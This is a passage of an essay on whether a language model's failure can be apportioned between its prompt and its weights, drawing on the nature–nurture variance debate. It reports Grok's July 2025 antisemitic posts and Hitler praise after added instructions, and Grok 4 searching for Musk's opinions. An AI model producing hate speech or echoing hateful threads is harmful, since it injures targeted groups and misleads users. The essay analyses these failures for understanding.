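# Can blame for a language model's failure be split between its prompt and its weights?

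## What does it mean to blame the prompt or the weights?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, writes by continuing text. Its output depends on the text it is continuing, which is mostly the prompt, and on its weights, which are numbers set during training that stay fixed while people use the model. When a model produces something harmful, people tend to blame either the prompt, because somebody gave the model bad instructions, or the weights, because its developer trained it badly. In July 2025, people gave both explanations for Grok's harmful output within a few days.

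Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and users of the social network X can bring it into a conversation by tagging its account. On 8 July 2025 that account posted praise of Hitler and antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Users had not asked for some of the Nazi references, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). xAI switched off the text replies that afternoon. Late on 11 July it apologised and said that an update to software upstream of the chatbot, made at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, had added a set of old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI called this root cause "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

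xAI said its staff looked for the cause by running ablations, which means removing a part, running the system again and checking whether the fault goes away. They settled on three passages. One told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to pick up the tone and context of a post and "Reflect that in your response". The third asked for engaging replies that sound human. xAI said these passages led Grok to continue any leanings already present in a thread, including hate speech.

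Other people found it hard to believe that a few lines could do so much. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *No, Grok, No*, looked at a milder line that xAI had recently put in Grok's published instructions, about not shying away from politically incorrect claims, and was "very confident" that the same line would have caused nothing of the kind in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. That was a prediction and not a test, and it came before xAI named the lines it blamed. But the thought carries over. Perhaps a model with other weights would have read the three passages and turned out merely rude. Musk's own explanation leaned partly that way: he said in a livestream, as PC Gamer reported, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which sounds like a complaint about the model. (Later he blamed "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate it, so the prompt and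 the users came in for their share too.)

### From weights and context to words

At each step a language model takes in its whole context, meaning the prompt plus whatever it has already written, and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, a step that engineers call sampling, adds it to the context and runs the model again. For a reply made up of tokens w1, w2, w3 and so on:

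P(reply | prompt) = P(w1 | prompt) × P(w2 | prompt, w1) × P(w3 | prompt, w1, w2) × …

The same weights produce every factor on the right-hand side. Because tokens are drawn at random, the same model and prompt can produce a decent reply on one run and a vile one on the next. Each token also joins the context, so a bad start makes a bad continuation more likely. Mowshowitz suspected something similar in Grok's case. He thought that once the text contained ugly claims, the model continued it the way people who make such claims would.

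The weights come from training, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes in a guide for lay readers. In pre-training, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and has it predict each next token. If it confidently predicts "the" after "to be or not to", a score called the loss goes up, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make "the" less likely there and "be" more likely. In post-training, the developer shapes the model into an assistant, for example by having people rate its replies. If the model produces hate speech on request and a rater marks the reply as bad, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make such replies less likely.

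Post-training also teaches a model to follow its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, as the 80,000 Hours documentary *MechaHitler* mentions in passing. The effect of an instruction therefore depends partly on the weights. Training determines how far a model will follow a line such as "Reflect that in your response", and whether it will stop when the post in question was written by a neo-Nazi.

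Prompts usually have several authors. The deployer, whoever puts the model into a product, writes the system prompt and often keeps it hidden from users, as Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech explained to 404 Media. Users write their messages, and documents and search results add text written by other people. A request to Grok on X came with other people's posts attached, and Mowshowitz warned that messages could also contain invisible instructions, so a screenshot of a shocking reply might not show the whole prompt. xAI both developed and deployed Grok, but a company can also build a product on a model that someone else trained.

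### What would decide between the two readings

xAI's sentence about independence can mean that the update of 7 July changed the prompt and left the weights alone. This is probably true, and xAI is well placed to know. It can also mean that the weights did not matter, so that any model with those instructions would have posted the same things. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* summed up the apology as blaming a faulty system prompt "rather than the underlying language model", and a reader could easily take that in the stronger sense. But from the fact that nobody touched the weights that night, nothing follows about what other weights would have done.

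A test of the stronger claim needs four sets of runs, all on the threads that set Grok off:

| | Without the added instructions | With the added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Grok's weights of 8 July** | Fault gone, according to xAI, which re-ran the offending threads after deleting the lines | Antisemitic posts |
| **Other models' weights** | xAI reported no runs | xAI reported no runs |

The ablations belong to the top row and are good evidence that, given Grok's weights, the added lines made the difference, though xAI gave no counts. The dispute is about the bottom-right cell. If an earlier Grok, Claude and Gemini all turned antisemitic about as often when given the same instructions and threads, xAI could fairly say that the choice of model hardly mattered, at least among those models. If they almost never did, the failure needed both the added lines and something about Grok's weights.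 A result in between is quite possible, and then the answer would depend on which other models were compared.

Reporters at the New York Times ran a test of this general kind on Grok's politics, though not on the Hitler posts. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that they asked Grok 41 survey questions under system prompts xAI had used at different dates. A version of Grok for businesses, without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right but about a third to the left, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) quotes. So changing the prompt can shift a model's answers a long way without shifting them all in the direction its author wanted. This helps xAI's case a little, but the bottom row of the table is still empty.

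The cause in the top row is also less clear than it looks, because more than one thing changed that week. Musk had announced a "significantly" improved Grok on 4 July. 80,000 Hours cites "decent evidence" that xAI had quietly switched the account to a new reasoning model over the holiday weekend, which xAI has not confirmed. The published system prompt had changed too. Mowshowitz collected milder examples, such as replies about Jewish executives and "subversive" themes in Hollywood, and placed them before the worst posts. If some of those came before 11 pm on 7 July, the added instructions cannot have caused them. Reports that the private version of Grok stayed normal throughout point to the prompt only if both versions ran on the same weights.

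Outsiders could not check most of this. Willison (2025), an independent AI researcher, noticed that the line about offending the politically correct was missing from xAI's published history of system prompts, and the company has disclosed little about Grok's training. Read, a newsletter writer, guessed in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that a badly worded prompt and new training data had both contributed. That seems a reasonable guess, and about as much as anyone could conclude without the weights.

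### One post or a thousand

"Grok's failure" can refer to a single post or to how often such posts appeared. Members of Congress from both parties cited a rate in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), complaining that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. But 80,000 Hours also describes the account praising Hitler when a user baited it and then calling him a genocidal monster in the follow-up. People shared screenshots of the praise. Users could try as many times as they liked, and the worst results spread most widely, so the famous posts are a poor guide to how often the model failed.

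Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Grok produced an antisemitic reply once in 10,000 tries before the update and 100 times in 10,000 after it. An investigator can establish by counting over many runs that the added lines raised the rate a hundredfold. A particular reply from the afternoon of 8 July very probably would not have appeared without the lines, but the counts do not quite settle this, since Grok sometimes produced such replies without them. A claim about that one reply needs some account of what would have happened on that occasion, with that thread and that draw of tokens.

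### Four questions in one word

People who blame the prompt or the weights are usually answering several questions at once. One is what caused the failure. There is fairly strong evidence that the added lines were a cause, but the part Grok's weights played remains open. Another is how much difference each cause made, which requires measuring how far the failure rate falls when someone removes the lines and when someone swaps the model. A real cause can make little difference, or make a large difference in one model and almost none in another.

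The causes of a failure do not alone settle who should answer for it. The signatories of the U.S. Senate letter questioned xAI about both the weights and the prompt. They asked what the company keeps out of its training data, how it tests Grok before an update, and what stops staff from changing the prompts without review. Users may also be held responsible. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* that xAI sued a man in July 2026 for allegedly using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, while plaintiffs in other lawsuits were arguing the opposite about who is responsible.

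Another question is what to change. xAI deleted the added instructions and said this solved the problem. But according to 80,000 Hours, Musk announced soon after Grok came back that the company was giving up on fixing it through the system prompt alone, because several hours of trying had not produced a version he liked. Grok 4, which xAI launched that same week, had a related fault. When a user asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. xAI patched the prompt with a line telling the model to rely on its "independent analysis", which Willison (2025) found among the published changes. The Decoder (2025) also reported xAI's promise that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". The company evidently thought the fault lay in the model and edited the prompt first because that was quicker.

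### Weights as genes, prompts as environments

Biology has an older version of this problem. A plant's height depends on both its genes and its environment (soil, water and light), and neither produces a plant without the other. The argument about Grok is similar, with the weights in the place of the genes, the prompt in the place of the environment and the model's output in the place of the trait. Biologists and philosophers have argued for a century over whether a trait can be divided between genes and environment. Some of their results concern the form of the problem more than living things, above all Richard Lewontin's argument that dividing up the variation in a population does not divide up the causes of a trait.

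Comparing weights to genes and prompts to environment is inexact, though mostly in ways that make the investigator's work easier. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them exactly and run the copy ten thousand times in the same context, whereas each cloned plant grows only once, in slightly different soil. xAI could remove one line from a prompt and leave every other word unchanged, but nobody can remove just one week from a childhood. The match between weights and genes is weaker because training is a long exposure to text, which in some respects resembles an upbringing more than an inheritance. "Weights" here means everything already in place when the prompt arrives.

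The other difference is that people are responsible for both the weights and the prompt behind Grok's failure, whereas usually nobody is responsible for a plant's genes or for a dry summer. xAI trained the weights and added the instructions in an update, and users wrote the posts that Grok echoed.

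## What did the debate over genes and environment establish?

No plant grows without both genes and soil, so geneticists soon stopped asking how much of one plant's height comes from its genes. In *Heritability and Etiology*, Egeland (2023) defends measuring genetic influence but agrees that nobody can split a person's 70 kg into kilograms from genes and kilograms from environment. Geneticists instead asked why the plants in a field differ in height. Both the seeds and the soil vary, so it sounds reasonable to ask how much of the variation in height is associated with each.

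When several language models are tested with several prompts, the matching question is how much of the variation in failure rates is associated with the choice of model and how much with the choice of prompt. Biologists have argued since the 1930s about whether anyone can learn about causes by answering this kind of question.

### Fisher's percentages and Hogben's flies

In 1918 R. A. Fisher, a founder of population genetics, introduced a method for dividing variation among its causes. He measured variation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Unlike standard deviations, the variances produced by independent causes add up to the total, so Fisher could assign each cause a percentage of it. For human height he assigned 54 per cent to differences in ancestry and 46 per cent to differences among the genes that brothers and sisters draw from the same parents. These add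 up to 100 per cent, and he thought it very unlikely that causes outside heredity made up even 5 per cent.

The sum works only if the causes are independent. Tabery (2007), in *Causation in the Nature-Nurture Debate*, points out that Fisher could ignore this while he took the environment to be negligible. Then in 1919 he went to work at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station, to study how the environment affects crops. In 1923 he and a colleague, W. A. Mackenzie, published a trial of twelve potato varieties. They manured only one half of a small field, planted every variety three times in each half, and gave different rows within each plot different potash dressings. They warned that if some varieties responded to manure more than others, a trial with a single manure could not show which variety was better in general. But the differences in response were no larger than chance would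 produce. Fisher concluded that the varieties all responded alike, and he repeated the point using the same trial in his textbook two years later.

Lancelot Hogben came to the problem from experiments on developing animals. In February 1933 he wrote to Fisher to ask whether saying that 90 per cent of the variance is due to heredity means that the variance would fall by only 10 per cent if everyone had the same environment, or that it would fall by 90 per cent if everyone had the same genes. Fisher replied that the two statements were equivalent, so long as each genotype had the same chance of encountering each environment. Hogben thought Fisher had missed the difficulty, and sent him counts of the facets in the eyes of two strains of fruit fly, which the biologist Krafka had reared at different temperatures.

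| Eye facets | 15 °C | 25 °C |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-bar flies** | 189 | 74 |
| **Ultra-bar flies** | 52 | 25 |

With equal numbers of flies in the four cells, the variance is 3,906. Making the environment uniform raises the variance to 4,692 if all the flies grow at 15 °C, but lowers it to 600 if they all grow at 25 °C. Making the genes uniform instead lowers it to 3,306 with only low-bar flies and to 182 with only ultra-bar flies. Hogben asked which of these figures was supposed to be the contribution of heredity or of environment.

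Fisher's analysis of variance, applied to the same four numbers, assigns 55 per cent of the variance to strain, 32 per cent to temperature and 12 per cent to their interaction. Making the temperature uniform would cut the variance by 85 per cent at one temperature and raise it by 20 per cent at the other. Temperature's 32 per cent share therefore does not mean that a uniform temperature would cut the variance by about a third. The 12 per cent interaction, which many people would be tempted to ignore, is large enough to cause the difference between the two outcomes.

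Fisher reasonably replied that Hogben should count in proportions, which means using a logarithmic scale. Low-bar flies have 3.6 times as many facets as ultra-bar flies at 15 °C and 3.0 times as many at 25 °C. Because the ratio is nearly constant, the interaction shrinks to less than 1 per cent on the logarithmic scale. The same can happen with failure rates. If an added instruction raises one model's failures per 10,000 from 1 to 10 and another's from 10 to 100, there is a large interaction in the number of extra failures but none in the ratios, because both rates rise tenfold. Any claim about interaction therefore needs a stated scale.

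A change of scale does not always help, though. Tabery notes that it cannot remove an interaction in which the genotypes swap places, so that each does better than the other somewhere. It also fails on another of Hogben's examples, a strain of fruit fly with a gene for a deformed abdomen. In dry bottles these flies look exactly like normal ones, and in damp bottles they do not. No scale can make a difference of zero equal to a difference that isn't zero. (If the instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts turned out to have no effect whatever on some other model, that would be an interaction of this stubborn kind.)

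Two years later Fisher complained to a colleague that Hogben's camp was "making a great song" about interactions whose importance nobody had proved. Fisher was a eugenicist and Hogben a socialist who attacked eugenics, so each had a motive for favoring his own conclusion. But Tabery argues that they also meant different things by interaction. Fisher used what Tabery calls the biometric concept, in which interaction is a statistical quantity, the amount by which the separate effects of genotype and environment fail to add up to their joint effect. It complicated his calculations, and he hoped to find it small or make it small. Hogben saw interaction as part of how organisms develop, which Tabery calls the developmental concept. Each combination of genotype and environment produces its own pattern of growth, and some of the variation in a population comes from these combinations.

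A process can involve interaction in one sense but not the other. A statistician may find no interaction among the potatoes, even though every potato grew through a continuous exchange between its genes and its soil. Weights and prompts likewise jointly produce every token, whatever the failure rates show. So two people may both be right when one says that prompt and weights "interact" and the other says that there is no interaction, because the first may mean how tokens are produced and the second may mean the pattern in failure rates.

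### The linear model and heritability

The percentages come from an equation that describes one individual at a time. For a plant of height Y:

Y − m = (G − m) + (E − m) + GE + e

Here m is the mean height of all the plants in the trial, G is the mean height of the plants that share this plant's genotype, and E is the mean height of the plants grown in the same soil as this one. Statisticians call the deviations G − m and E − m main effects. The interaction, GE, is what remains of the mean height of this genotype in this soil after subtracting m and both main effects. The last term, e, is error, meaning the accidents of growth and measurement that make this plant differ from others of the same genotype in the same soil.

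Squaring each term and averaging over all the plants gives the variances. If every genotype is spread over the soils in the same proportions, they add up:

V(total) = V(genotype) + V(environment) + V(interaction) + V(error)

If good seed tends to end up in good soil, the equation needs another term for that covariance. Heritability, in the broad sense, is V(genotype) divided by V(total), which is the genotype's share of the variance, from 0 to 1. Breeders often use a narrower version that counts only the additive effects of genes. Introductory accounts tend to leave out the interaction term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability*, many evolutionary biologists assume that the interaction is generally small, although the equation without it is hardly ever true.

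Everything in the linear model is an average over the plants that happen to be in the trial. A norm of reaction instead keeps each genotype's responses, in a table or curve that gives its outcome in each environment. On a graph of height against temperature, each genotype has its own line. If the lines are parallel, the difference between genotypes is the same in every environment, so there is no interaction. Lines that spread apart or cross show that genotype and environment interact. A language model's norm of reaction is a list of how often it fails under each prompt. The top row of the four-cell table for Grok's failure was a norm of reaction with two entries.

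### Three trials of the same plants

Here is an invented example with two genotypes and three soils. Heights are in centimetres. Each combination of genotype and soil has the same number of plants, and plants within a combination all grow to the same height, so there is no error.

| | Cold soil | Mild soil | Warm soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Genotype 1** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Genotype 2** | 30 | 20 | 10 |

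Both genotypes respond strongly to temperature, but in opposite directions. Suppose three researchers study these plants, one using all three soils, one using the cold and mild soils, and one using only the cold soil.

| Soils in the trial | Total variance | Genotype | Environment | Interaction | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cold, mild, warm** | 66.7 | 0 | 0 | 66.7 | 0 |
| **Cold, mild** | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0.5 |
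| **Cold only** | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With all three soils, each genotype averages 20 and so does each soil, so there are no main effects and all of the variance is interaction. Without the warm soil, genotype 1 averages 15 and genotype 2 averages 25, and genotype accounts for half of the variance. With only the cold soil, genotype accounts for all of it, which gives a heritability of 1. A fourth researcher who used only warm soil would also report a heritability of 1, but would find genotype 1 taller instead of genotype 2.

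The equation for a single plant also changes with the soils included in the trial. A plant of genotype 1 in cold soil is 10 cm tall in every trial that includes it, and the general mean is always 20 cm, so its deviation is −10. In the trial with three soils, that −10 is all interaction. In the trial with two soils, it is −5 for genotype and −5 for interaction, and in cold soil alone it is −10 for genotype. The terms change even though the plant doesn't, because G and E are averages that include other plants in the trial.

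The same numbers could describe two models instead of the genotypes, three prompts instead of the soils, and failures per hundred runs instead of the heights. A tester who used only the first prompt would correctly calculate that all of the variation lay between the models, while a tester who used all three would correctly calculate that neither the model nor the prompt had any average effect.

### Lewontin's case against dividing variance

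In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen argued that IQ was highly heritable and suggested that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans might be genetic. The geneticist Richard Lewontin answered in 1974 with a short paper, which a journal later reprinted as Lewontin (2006), *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. To challenge the belief that a highly heritable trait must be hard to change, he criticized the whole practice of estimating causes from variances.

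He objected mainly that the analysis is local. The result depends on which genotypes and environments are present and how common each is, so it describes one population at one time. He insisted that this was worse than ordinary sampling error. A pollster who draws a random sample of voters can estimate a figure for all voters. But the soils in which a species grows are not a random sample of the soils in which it could grow, so there is no overall figure to estimate. The three researchers with their trays of soil have the same problem, and using a larger tray of cold soil would not bring the third researcher's result closer to the first's.

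Lewontin then argued that the separation of causes was an illusion, because each factor's share of the variation depends on how the other factor is distributed. In the trials above, the genotype's share went from zero to 100 per cent when only the soils changed. The environment's share likewise changes when the three soils stay the same and only the mix of genotypes changes. If genotype 1 makes up three-quarters of the plants instead of half, the average height becomes 15 in cold soil, 20 in mild and 25 in warm, and the environment's share rises from zero to a quarter. With genotype 1 alone, it is 100 per cent.

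He also made Hogben's point about removing a source of variation, and blamed Jensen among others for getting it wrong. We can't use the environment's share of the variance to predict how much variance would disappear if everyone had the same environment. In the example with three soils, that share is zero, but the variance rises from 66.7 to 100 if every plant grows in cold soil and falls to zero if every plant grows in mild soil.

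Another of his objections is less famous but probably more useful to people who test language models. Every term in the equation is in units of the trait. E − m is in centimetres, and soil temperature does not appear in the equation. A small environmental component can therefore mean that the plants are insensitive to temperature or that the soils were all about equally warm, and the analysis cannot distinguish the two. Similarly, if a tester reports that the prompt accounted for 5 per cent of the variation in failures, the models may have been robust to changes in the prompt, or the prompts may have been twenty paraphrases of one request.

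Lewontin allowed one exception. If the norms of reaction are parallel, the difference between two genotypes is the same in every environment, so it doesn't matter which environments the researcher used. He thought that people assumed this far too readily. They would find little interaction in one analysis and assume that there was little in general, but a narrow range of environments tends to hide interaction. (The trial with cold soil alone cannot reveal any, because it measures each genotype in only one environment.) His main evidence was an experiment on fruit flies by Dobzhansky and Spassky, who measured how well the larvae of many strains survived at three temperatures. A few strains did badly at all three, but most did well at some temperatures and worse at others, and their norms of reaction often crossed.

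He ended by asking his colleagues to stop looking for better ways of "estimating useless quantities".

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, identified a weakness in Lewontin's own examples. Lewontin drew his norms of reaction along a single measured quantity, such as temperature, but in most real trials the environments are places, which differ in dozens of ways. Taylor took another of Lewontin's illustrations, two plant varieties grown in soil from four locations, and invented heights for the plants. Location accounted for 69 per cent of the variance, variety for 15 per cent and interaction for 15 per cent. Nobody could tell from the 69 per cent whether the plants lacked nitrogen or water, or whether both varieties were responding to the same thing. Prompts are more like places than temperatures, because they too differ in many ways at once.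 Learning that "the prompt" mattered to Grok's output did not tell xAI which lines were to blame.

### What the defenders answered

The philosopher Neven Sesardic replied to Lewontin in 1993 and in several later papers. Oftedal (2005) compares the two in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*. According to Oftedal, Sesardic argues that a local analysis can still be causal, and that researchers can extend a result to environments close to those they sampled, even without parallel norms of reaction. He also argues that parallel norms are not as rare as Lewontin supposed, and that heritability estimates are useful, for instance in identifying which factors deserve further study in cancer research.

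Oftedal accepts the claim about local causes, which is hard to deny. If changing one factor changes the outcome in a given setting, the factor is a cause in that setting. A genotype that adds 20 cm in cold soil is a cause of the extra height there, whatever it does in warm soil. She explains the dispute between Sesardic and Lewontin with a distinction she adapts from the philosopher Fred Dretske. When someone presses a key and a cursor moves, the key press is the triggering cause. The wiring and the software are structuring causes, background conditions without which the key would do nothing. On her account, Sesardic treats the genetic differences as triggers and holds the background fixed, while Lewontin keeps pointing out that the background can change. xAI did the same as Sesardic when it named the added instructions as the root cause and treated Grok's weights as fixed. Engineers looking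 for a fault usually have to hold something fixed, and doing so is a mistake only if they forget that they did it.

She is less convinced by the rest. Extending a result to nearby environments requires knowing which environments are near, and nobody knows that for a trait such as IQ. Two families in the same income bracket may differ in a way that affects it. This objection applies fairly well to prompts, since two system prompts can differ by a single sentence and produce very different behaviour. She finds that Sesardic offers no direct evidence that parallel norms are common and mostly cites writers who have failed to detect interactions in human behaviour. But she does not think Lewontin can simply extend the fruit-fly results to people either. She accepts the cancer example because the researcher there wants only a shortlist of factors to investigate.

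Egeland's defence is more modest than Sesardic's. He argues that a heritability above zero raises the probability that genetic differences cause some of the differences in a trait, because causes are typically associated with their effects and changing a cause typically changes its effect. He sets aside cases with large interaction or covariance. He also argues from the equation that, since the total variance is by definition a sum that includes V(genotype), changing V(genotype) should change the total. This part seems weak, because Lewontin's complaint was that the equation balances by definition. The conclusion is still reasonable, but a heritability of zero does not show that genetic differences have no effect. In the trial with three soils, the heritability is zero, yet swapping the genotype changes a plant's height by 20 cm in two of the three soils.

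Much of this part of the dispute does not arise with language models. Researchers in human genetics have to rely on twins and family resemblance, so something else may explain the associations they find. A tester can run every model on every prompt. If one model fails more often than another on the same set of prompts, and chance does not explain it, then the choice of model made the difference on that set. The problem of range remains, because the result may not hold for other prompts.

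### What a variance share means when there is interaction

In *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, Lu and Bourrat (2022) ask what heritability would have to mean to be a causal quantity. They write down how each variable depends on the others, then work out what would happen if someone set one of them directly. They propose that heritability should be the share of a trait's variance that disappears when every individual gets the same genotype, and they apply this definition to two imaginary populations, each with two genotypes spread evenly over three environments.

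| | Height in environments 1, 2, 3 | Heritability | Variance removed if all plants have this genotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No interaction, genotype 1** | 5, 10, 15 | 60% | 60% |
| **No interaction, genotype 2** | 15, 20, 25 | 60% | 60% |
| **Interaction, genotype 1** | 5, 10, 15 | 50.3% | 66.4% |
| **Interaction, genotype 2** | 27, 20, 13 | 50.3% | 34.2% |

The proposal works when genotype and environment don't interact. Heritability is 60 per cent, and giving all the plants the same genotype removes 60 per cent of the variance, whichever genotype it is. This answers the objection that variance shares have nothing to do with causes. When genotype and environment do interact, the amount of variance removed has two possible values, depending on which genotype the plants are given, and heritability matches neither.

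Heritability, 50.3, does equal the average of 66.4 and 34.2. As long as genotypes and environments are independent, a factor's variance share always equals the average reduction in variance from fixing that factor at each of its values, weighted by how common the values are. So even when the factors interact, the share has an exact causal meaning. It is the expected reduction from fixing the factor at a value picked at random from the population. Lu and Bourrat doubt that this average is very useful and fear that it would mislead people. The example with three soils supports their doubt. Fixing the temperature at cold or at warm raises the variance by half, and fixing it at mild removes the variance altogether. The average of −50, +100 and −50 per cent is correctly zero, but that doesn't help a gardener choose a temperature. A company also doesn't pick its system prompt at random from a test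 set, so the average may not describe the effect of the prompt it chooses.

A different objection applies even without interaction. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, argues that the strength of a cause is always relative to some alternative. He defines it as the effect with the cause present minus the effect with a stated alternative in its place, keeping the background appropriately constant. His example is a farmer with three strains of corn and three fertilisers.

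| Height in cm | SuperGro | FastGro | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expensive strain** | 145 | 115 | 85 |
| **Normal strain** | 140 | 110 | 80 |
| **Cheap strain** | 135 | 105 | 75 |

The norms of reaction are parallel, the case that Lewontin exempted. The squared deviations total 5,400 for fertiliser and 150 for strain, so fertiliser's share of the variance is 36 times as large. Suppose that the farmer uses all the strains and fertilisers equally and has the money for one change. She could switch entirely to the Expensive strain, which would raise the average height from 110 to 115 cm. Or she could buy enough SuperGro for 40 per cent of the plants instead of a third, which would raise the average to 113 cm. Switching strain makes the larger difference because it is a big change and the extra SuperGro is a small one. If she could afford SuperGro for half of the plants, the average would reach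 117.5 cm, and fertiliser would make the larger difference.

Northcott concludes that analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring how strong a cause is, since it gives one result for the population as it stands and doesn't specify what the cause is being compared with. That is a little harsh, because he computes his own answers from the same table that the analysis uses. But he is right that the result is not enough by itself. We can measure how much difference a prompt made to a failure rate only by comparing it with a specific alternative prompt. For Grok the obvious alternative was the same prompt without the added lines, but there is no such obvious alternative for the weights.

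### Which of Lewontin's points survive

His arithmetic is correct. Variance shares depend on which genotypes and environments are sampled, each factor's share depends on the distribution of the other, and removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. Six numbers are enough to check this. Lu and Bourrat, who view heritability more favorably than he did, reach Hogben's result through their own argument.

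Lewontin was wrong to infer that an analysis of variance isn't causal because its results are local. Lu and Bourrat borrow a distinction from the philosopher Kenneth Waters between actual and potential difference makers. An actual difference maker is a factor that varies in a population and produces variation there, and it is reasonable to ask which factors do this without asking what would happen in every possible environment. A company that runs one product with five system prompts and two models, for example, may want to know what accounts for the differences in its failure rates. It can use an analysis of variance to find out, for those prompts and models. Lewontin therefore went too far in calling the method useless, though Oftedal suspects that he was thinking mainly of IQ and social policy when he wrote that and would have tolerated more modest uses.

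How common interaction is in human behaviour remains an open question, because nobody can raise the same person in twenty environments. Lewontin said in 1974 that norms of reaction for complex human traits were impossible to measure, and that researchers had done very little to measure them even in plants and animals. Norms of reaction are easy to measure for language models, because a tester can rerun the same weights on many prompts. Once several models' norms are known, the variance shares can be calculated for any mix of those models and prompts. The norms can't be recovered from the shares, because a share of 50 per cent is compatible with endless different tables of results, including some in which the models' ranking changes from one prompt to another.

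Researchers still have to justify the mix of prompts they test. Plants in a meadow grow in a real distribution of soils, even if it is temporary, whereas a researcher chooses the prompts in a test set. Adding ten harmless prompts can change every percentage. A deployer could do better by weighting each prompt by how often users send similar ones, and the shares would then describe one product during one period.

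## Can a single failure be divided into shares?

Variance shares describe differences among many plants or many runs, but people who complain about a chatbot usually have one reply and want to know how much of it came from the prompt. Lewontin dismissed the matching question about plants before he discussed variances. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, he wrote, we can measure what each contributed by counting his bricks. But if one man lays all the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, we can't find out who built more of the wall by comparing the volume of bricks with the volume of mortar.

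He distinguished this from the similar-sounding question of whether one cause or another was at work. A doctor can ask whether a child has a disorder because of a single rare gene or because of ordinary genes in an unlucky environment, and at least in principle each child belongs in one group or the other. An investigator could likewise sort Grok's antisemitic replies into those that would have appeared without the added instructions and those that wouldn't. That sorting is useful, but it doesn't divide any single reply, because Grok's weights and some prompt together produced every reply in both groups.

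Lewontin allowed that a single event can be divided among its causes if they are completely independent. In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober showed that the absence of interaction is not enough to make such a division possible.

### Gravity, electricity and Jane's height

Sober's example of an effect that can be divided between its causes is a particle on which both gravity and electricity act. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that gravity pulls the particle down with a force of 3 newtons and an electric field pulls it down with 6. Gravity then contributes a third of the total 9 newtons. We can check this by switching off the field, which leaves 3, or by removing gravity, which leaves 6. If the field pulled upwards instead, "a third" would no longer mean much, but we could still say that gravity contributed 3 newtons down and electricity 6 newtons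 up. This works because each force contributes the same amount whether or not the other is present, and both contributions are measured in newtons.

His bad case is the height of a person called Jane, who is, say, 180 cm tall. Without an environment (food, air, warmth) there would be no Jane, so her genes alone supply 0 cm. Without genes there would be no Jane either, so her environment alone also supplies 0 cm. These contributions don't add up to 180 cm, and her height isn't made of separate parts from her genes and her meals that anyone could count. So, unlike with the particle, we can't say how much each cause contributed.

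We can still ask how much difference each cause made to Jane's height, as long as we name an alternative, as Northcott did for the farmer's corn. Here is a table of the kind Sober used, with invented heights in centimetres. Jane has genotype 1 and grew up in environment 1.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Genotype 1** | 180 (Jane) | 160 | 170 |
| **Genotype 2** | 175 | 155 | 165 |
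| **Genotype 3** | 150 | 130 | 140 |

If the alternatives are genotype 2 and environment 2, Jane's genes made a difference of 5 cm and her environment a difference of 20 cm. If they are genotype 3 and environment 3, the differences are 30 cm and 10 cm. Both calculations are correct, and Jane's genes, childhood and height are the same in both. We can find gravity's contribution by looking only at the particle, but whether Jane's genes made more difference than her environment depends on which alternative genotype and environment we choose.

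This table has no interaction, so it is the case Lewontin exempted. But parallel norms of reaction don't divide Jane's 180 cm into shares, and we still have to choose the alternatives.

Sober's example of a cannon shows that the trouble needn't come from our ignorance of how bodies grow. On flat ground, ignoring air resistance, a ball that leaves the barrel at speed v and angle θ lands at a distance of v² sin(2θ)/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 100 metres per second and 45 degrees, it lands about 1,020 metres away. We know everything relevant about this system, and we still can't say how many of those metres came from the powder and how many from the angle. With no speed the ball goes nowhere, and by the formula it also goes nowhere if the barrel is level. Lowering the barrel to 15 degrees would halve the distance, while lowering it to 40 degrees would shorten it by only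 about 15 metres.

Like the cannonball's flight, a single bad output from a language model can't be divided into shares just by recording every number in the calculation. If an engineer deletes the whole prompt, the model has nothing to reply to, and if she sets every weight to zero, it gives every token the same probability and produces gibberish. The bad output disappears either way, so each cause seems to deserve all the blame. To learn anything more specific, she has to choose another prompt and another set of weights to compare with the originals. The answer may well depend on whether she compares the prompt with a near-copy and the weights with those of a very different model, or the other way round.

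This happens with real tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) reports results for 18 models on families of four similar prompts, with six runs of each prompt. Among the top 12 models, in 61 to 85 per cent of the families where a model failed at all, it failed on only one prompt and solved the other three every time. So replacing a failing prompt with another from its family usually removes the failure, and the prompt seems to have made all the difference. The effect of replacing the weights is less predictable, because different models tend to fail on the same prompt. In families where at least three models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61 per cent of the failed runs on average, against 43 per cent if each model's failures had fallen on a random prompt. For the same wrong answer, the weights can therefore seem to have made no difference if we switch to a model that also fails on that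 prompt, or all the difference if we switch to one that succeeds.

### Four failure rates

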